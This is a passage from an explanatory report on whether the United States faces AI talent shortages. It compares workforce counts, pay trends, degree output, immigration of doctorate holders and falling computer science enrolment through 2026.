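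A rough adjustment shows how much the definition could matter. In 2025, the skills-based count of postings was three times the count from CSET's classifier. If the same ratio held for workers in 2019, the OECD's 580,000 would include only about 190,000 AI development workers, and their number would have grown to 2.7 times that by 2026. The real increase may have been smaller, because employers weren't yet asking for ChatGPT skills in 2019, so a mention of AI skills was probably a better sign of development work. CSET could make a better estimate by applying its formula to 2019, since it has already classified postings back to 2010 and Lightcast's profiles include people's previous jobs.

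## What the counts show about talent shortages

The 14 million and 519,000 figures cannot show whether the United States has too few AI workers, because they don't measure how many employers want. A shortage, or supply-demand gap, exists when employers want more workers of some kind, at current pay, than are available. A country with 500,000 AI developers would still have a shortage if employers wanted 700,000.

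### How to recognise a shortage

Fast-rising pay is the most direct sign of a talent shortage. Employers who can't find enough people usually offer more money, which draws some workers into the field and leads some employers to hire fewer people. If new workers are slow to arrive, pay keeps rising faster than in other fields. High pay alone is weak evidence of a shortage, since surgeons earn a lot even when hospitals have all the surgeons they need.

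New workers arrive faster in fields that are easier to enter. In Tech Brew's *AI Hiring Is Hard, but That Doesn't Mean There's a Skills Gap*, the MIT economist David Autor says every hot new field sets off a scramble for talent, but most AI tools don't take years of training to master. A shortage of surgeons or nuclear engineers is different because training new ones takes five to ten years.

The number of new graduates shows whether training is catching up with demand, and jobs that stay vacant for long suggest that it isn't. Low unemployment in an occupation would be another sign of a shortage, but Beech warns that changes in the federal unemployment figures are hard to attribute to something as diffuse as AI adoption.

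An employer can also struggle to hire when the country has enough workers. In *The reality of America's AI talent shortages* (The Hill), Diana Gehlhaus, a co-author of all three CSET papers from 2021, distinguishes a general lack of skilled people from shortages in one organisation or area. These local shortages can come from low pay, poor hiring practices, unusual job requirements or a lack of promotion prospects. If a government agency can't hire machine learning engineers because it pays too little, training more engineers may mostly benefit the companies that outbid it.

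### CSET's findings on five occupations

In *Labor Market Dynamics*, the second paper in CSET's 2021 series, Gehlhaus and Rahkovsky looked for these signs in changes in employment and pay between 2015 and 2019, focusing on five occupations. They concluded that some groups were more likely than others to have a shortage, but didn't claim to have proved any.

The strongest case for a shortage was in computer and information research scientists. Their employment and pay both grew extremely fast, and the job requires years of advanced study, so Gehlhaus and Rahkovsky concluded that demand probably exceeded supply. But this occupation made up only 0.2% of the potential AI talent pool in 2018.

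Employers also wanted many more software developers and data scientists, but universities produced more graduates in these fields. Computer science and engineering were the fastest-growing undergraduate majors between 2015 and 2018, with an increase of more than 200,000 new graduates, according to The Hill article. By October 2021, Gehlhaus and colleagues were describing the evidence on these two groups as mixed. They noted that at some universities, more students wanted computer science courses than the departments could teach. A shortage of places limits how many more developers higher pay can produce.

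Gehlhaus and Rahkovsky found no notable gap for project management specialists or user experience designers, who plan how people will use a product. The finding for project management specialists is somewhat less certain because they had no occupation code of their own before 2018.

The ten employers that CSET interviewed found top researchers with doctorates much harder to recruit than other technical staff. They reported no difficulty hiring software developers and data scientists in general, but struggled to find "exceptional" developers. A headcount doesn't show this kind of scarcity because it counts exceptional and mediocre developers the same.

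### Why demand and employment grew at different rates

CSET found that demand for AI workers grew at the same rate as demand for all workers between 2015 and 2019, yet employment in AI occupations grew more than three times as fast as total employment. CSET probably measured demand with job postings, since Murdick lists Burning Glass postings among the data for the paper. If so, the growth rates could differ because postings show how many people employers are trying to hire, while employment also depends on how many people leave.

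Suppose two occupations each have 100 workers and hire 20 a year, but 15 people leave the first and 19 leave the second. The first grows by 5% and the second by 1%. If postings and hires then rise by 10% in both, bringing annual hires to 22, while the number of leavers stays the same, the first gains seven workers and the second gains three. Employment still grows faster in the first occupation, even though demand rose by the same percentage in both.

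Employment can also grow faster than job postings when jobs become easier to fill, for example because more graduates are applying. In a general shortage, employers should instead post more and more jobs and fill fewer of them. CSET's finding is therefore mild evidence against a shortage across the whole pool, although the change in Census codes makes the employment figures uncertain.

### Pay and degrees as evidence

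International pay data also suggest that supply was keeping up. In *The supply, demand and characteristics of the AI workforce across OECD countries*, Green and Lamby found that hourly wages rose by an average of 7% for workers with AI skills between 2017 and 2019, compared with 9% for all workers. Over the same two years, the number of workers with AI skills grew by 63%, while total employment grew by 3%. Average weekly hours rose slightly for workers with AI skills and fell for everyone else. This is a sign of strong demand, because employers often ask existing staff to work longer before they hire.

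The wage figure is limited evidence because Green and Lamby couldn't observe the pay of individual workers with AI skills. They used the average wage in each occupation and gave more weight to occupations whose postings often asked for AI skills. If companies had doubled the pay of the few software developers who build AI, the average for all software developers would barely have moved. Green and Lamby also note that AI workers are more likely to receive part of their pay as shares in start-ups, which wage data may not include. Their results make a shortage across whole technical occupations unlikely, but can't rule one out among AI developers.

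The Council of Economic Advisers, however, concluded in January 2025 that the supply of AI talent appeared to lag behind demand. It had compared growth in postings for AI software jobs with growth in relevant degrees from 2015 to 2022.

| Measure | Average growth per year, 2015–2022 |
|---|---|
| Postings for AI software jobs | 31.7% |
| Bachelor's degrees relevant to AI software | 8.2% |
| Master's degrees relevant to AI software | 8.5% |
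| Doctorates relevant to AI software | 2.9% |

The figure for postings is hard to reconcile with another from the Council. Steady growth of 31.7% a year would have made postings almost seven times as numerous by 2022. But the Council reports that postings requiring AI skills rose by 257% between 2015 and 2023, to only about 3.6 times their original number. Either the number fell by almost half in 2023, the Council averaged very uneven yearly rates, or the two figures cover different postings. An increase of 257% over eight years is about 17% a year, which is still twice the growth in bachelor's degrees.

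Faster growth in jobs than in graduates doesn't prove a shortage. If 10,000 graduates a year compete for 1,000 jobs, the number of jobs can grow much faster than the number of graduates for years before employers run short of candidates. The Council acknowledges that its data don't allow a comparison of the actual numbers. It also stresses that degrees are only one source of workers, since people also immigrate or switch from other fields. Its evidence on pay is more direct but covers only one year. In one survey, AI professionals' salaries rose by 10% to 13% between 2021 and 2022.

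### Doctorates, immigration and certificates

The choice of count affects which policies seem sensible. Someone who starts from a pool of 14 million workers, a third of whom have no bachelor's degree, will tend to favour community colleges (which mostly offer two-year courses) and professional certificates, while someone who starts from a shortage of research scientists will favour more doctorates and easier immigration.

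Gehlhaus and colleagues set three goals: more Americans with doctorates in AI, a larger and more diverse supply of other technical workers, and basic AI education for everyone. For the first goal, they proposed graduate scholarships that could compete with private-sector salaries. For the second, they proposed tax credits for employers that train people in AI, funding for AI laboratories at community colleges, and national standards for AI certificates. They also wanted the federal government to hire AI staff based on certificates and past work.

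The evidence on shortages supports the proposal for more doctorates better than it supports the others. But new doctoral students need years to finish, while foreign graduates who stay in the country can start work at once. Non-citizens earned 59% of the AI-related doctorates that American universities awarded in 2022. The Council of Economic Advisers reports that more than half of the non-citizens with AI doctorates who left the country said immigration problems were relevant to their decision. It estimates that about as many people with such doctorates arrive as leave, so persuading more graduates to stay would increase the number in the country.

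CSET found no notable shortage of project managers or designers and only mixed evidence of one for software developers, so a shortage is a poor argument for certificates. A better argument, which CSET also makes, is that employers turn away capable people because they lack a degree. None of the ten companies reported hiring AI staff on the basis of certificates, though many considered them relevant, and several said they couldn't tell which ones met their needs. If these companies are typical, funding more certificate courses would achieve little until employers trust the certificates, so the proposals on standards and federal hiring should come first.

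### Can the wider pool fill the gap?

CSET's 2021 definition includes people who could do AI work with minor training, so its count does not show that the supply of AI workers is ample. These people can fill a shortage only if they want to move at the pay on offer, an employer is willing to take them, and they can do the particular job that is hard to fill. A short course would not qualify a marketing manager to work as a research scientist, and few of the people counted have a doctorate in a relevant subject.

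Even if very few of the 14 million people in the pool moved into ordinary AI development work, they could make a real difference there. If 1% became AI developers, that would be 140,000 people, more than a quarter of CSET's 2026 estimate of the AI development workforce.

There is some evidence that people do make such moves. Revelio Labs' *AI prompts a rise in career changes* (2026) reports that over a third of job changes are now into a different type of role. AI project coordinator is the fastest-growing destination for job-switchers, and AI engineer is in the top five. The ranking doesn't show how much training these people needed, and a small, new role can grow quickly without taking in many people.

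Green and Lamby found little sign that people learn AI through courses later in life. In the countries with data, 16% of workers with AI skills had taken training in the previous four weeks, compared with 18% of all workers with a degree. Only about a fifth of the AI workers' training was in computing. However, people who learn from colleagues on an AI project probably wouldn't report it as training, and software developers may most often move into AI this way.

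Many other members of the pool will probably learn to use AI in the jobs they already have. According to the Atlanta Fed's *By Degrees Measuring Employer Demand for AI Skills by Educational Requirements* (2025), demand for AI skills is growing in marketing, technical writing and management analysis. This supports CSET's goal of basic AI education, but it doesn't add to the supply of developers.

### Hiring, pay and enrolment by 2026

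CSET's findings on the five occupations cover the years before the pandemic and ChatGPT. More recent pay figures still suggest strong demand for technical workers. Wages in computer systems design have risen by 16.7% since autumn 2022, compared with 7.5% nationally, according to Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas figures republished by High5Test. In *Data scientists*, Richardson and Nezaj analysed the payroll records of more than 10,000 data scientists and found that demand was high and wage growth had recovered.

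Neither source separates people who build AI from their colleagues. Computer systems design is an industry, so its average pay covers everyone from programmers to office staff. That average can rise without anyone getting a raise if companies hire fewer low-paid beginners.

AI development jobs made up a growing share of postings in 2025, but postings in general have become a worse guide to hiring. Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) shows that the number of postings per hire rose by 264% in a year. This could mean that employers are struggling to find suitable people, or that they are advertising more jobs they don't urgently need to fill.

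Meanwhile, Iscenko and Millet (2026), summarised in Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*, found that job postings fell more in occupations whose tasks AI can do than in others. The fall began in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and they consider rising interest rates a better explanation than AI. A company looking for AI developers may therefore now find more experienced technical workers willing to switch.

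Student numbers have changed the most since 2021. CSET's view that universities were meeting the demand for software developers depended on rapid growth in computer science, and that growth has reversed. The National Student Clearinghouse's *Computer science enrollment is cooling* reports that enrolment in computer and information sciences fell at every type of institution in autumn 2025, by as much as 14.0% at graduate level. In spring 2026, it was 8.4% lower than a year earlier at four-year institutions and 11.2% lower at two-year ones, according to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Clearinghouse Enrollment Insights* (2026).

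Some students may have chosen a related subject instead. The National Student Clearinghouse's *Changing landscape of postsecondary education* counts nearly 80,000 students in data science and data analytics by autumn 2025, and these programmes are still growing. The programmes may prepare students for AI development as well as a general computing degree.

Most students who start a bachelor's degree in 2026 will graduate around 2030, so the fall in enrolment will reduce the supply of new developers only gradually. Whether it leads to a shortage depends on how many developers employers want by then. The fall in graduate enrolment is more worrying because CSET found its clearest evidence of a gap among research scientists. Falling enrolment at two-year institutions also hurts the community-college route that CSET wanted to expand.

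AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, make headcounts a weaker measure of how much AI research a country can do. A laboratory can get much more done than another with the same number of researchers if it can afford far more computing power to run agents. Agents could reduce the demand for researchers by doing part of their work, or increase it by making each researcher more productive and so more worth hiring.
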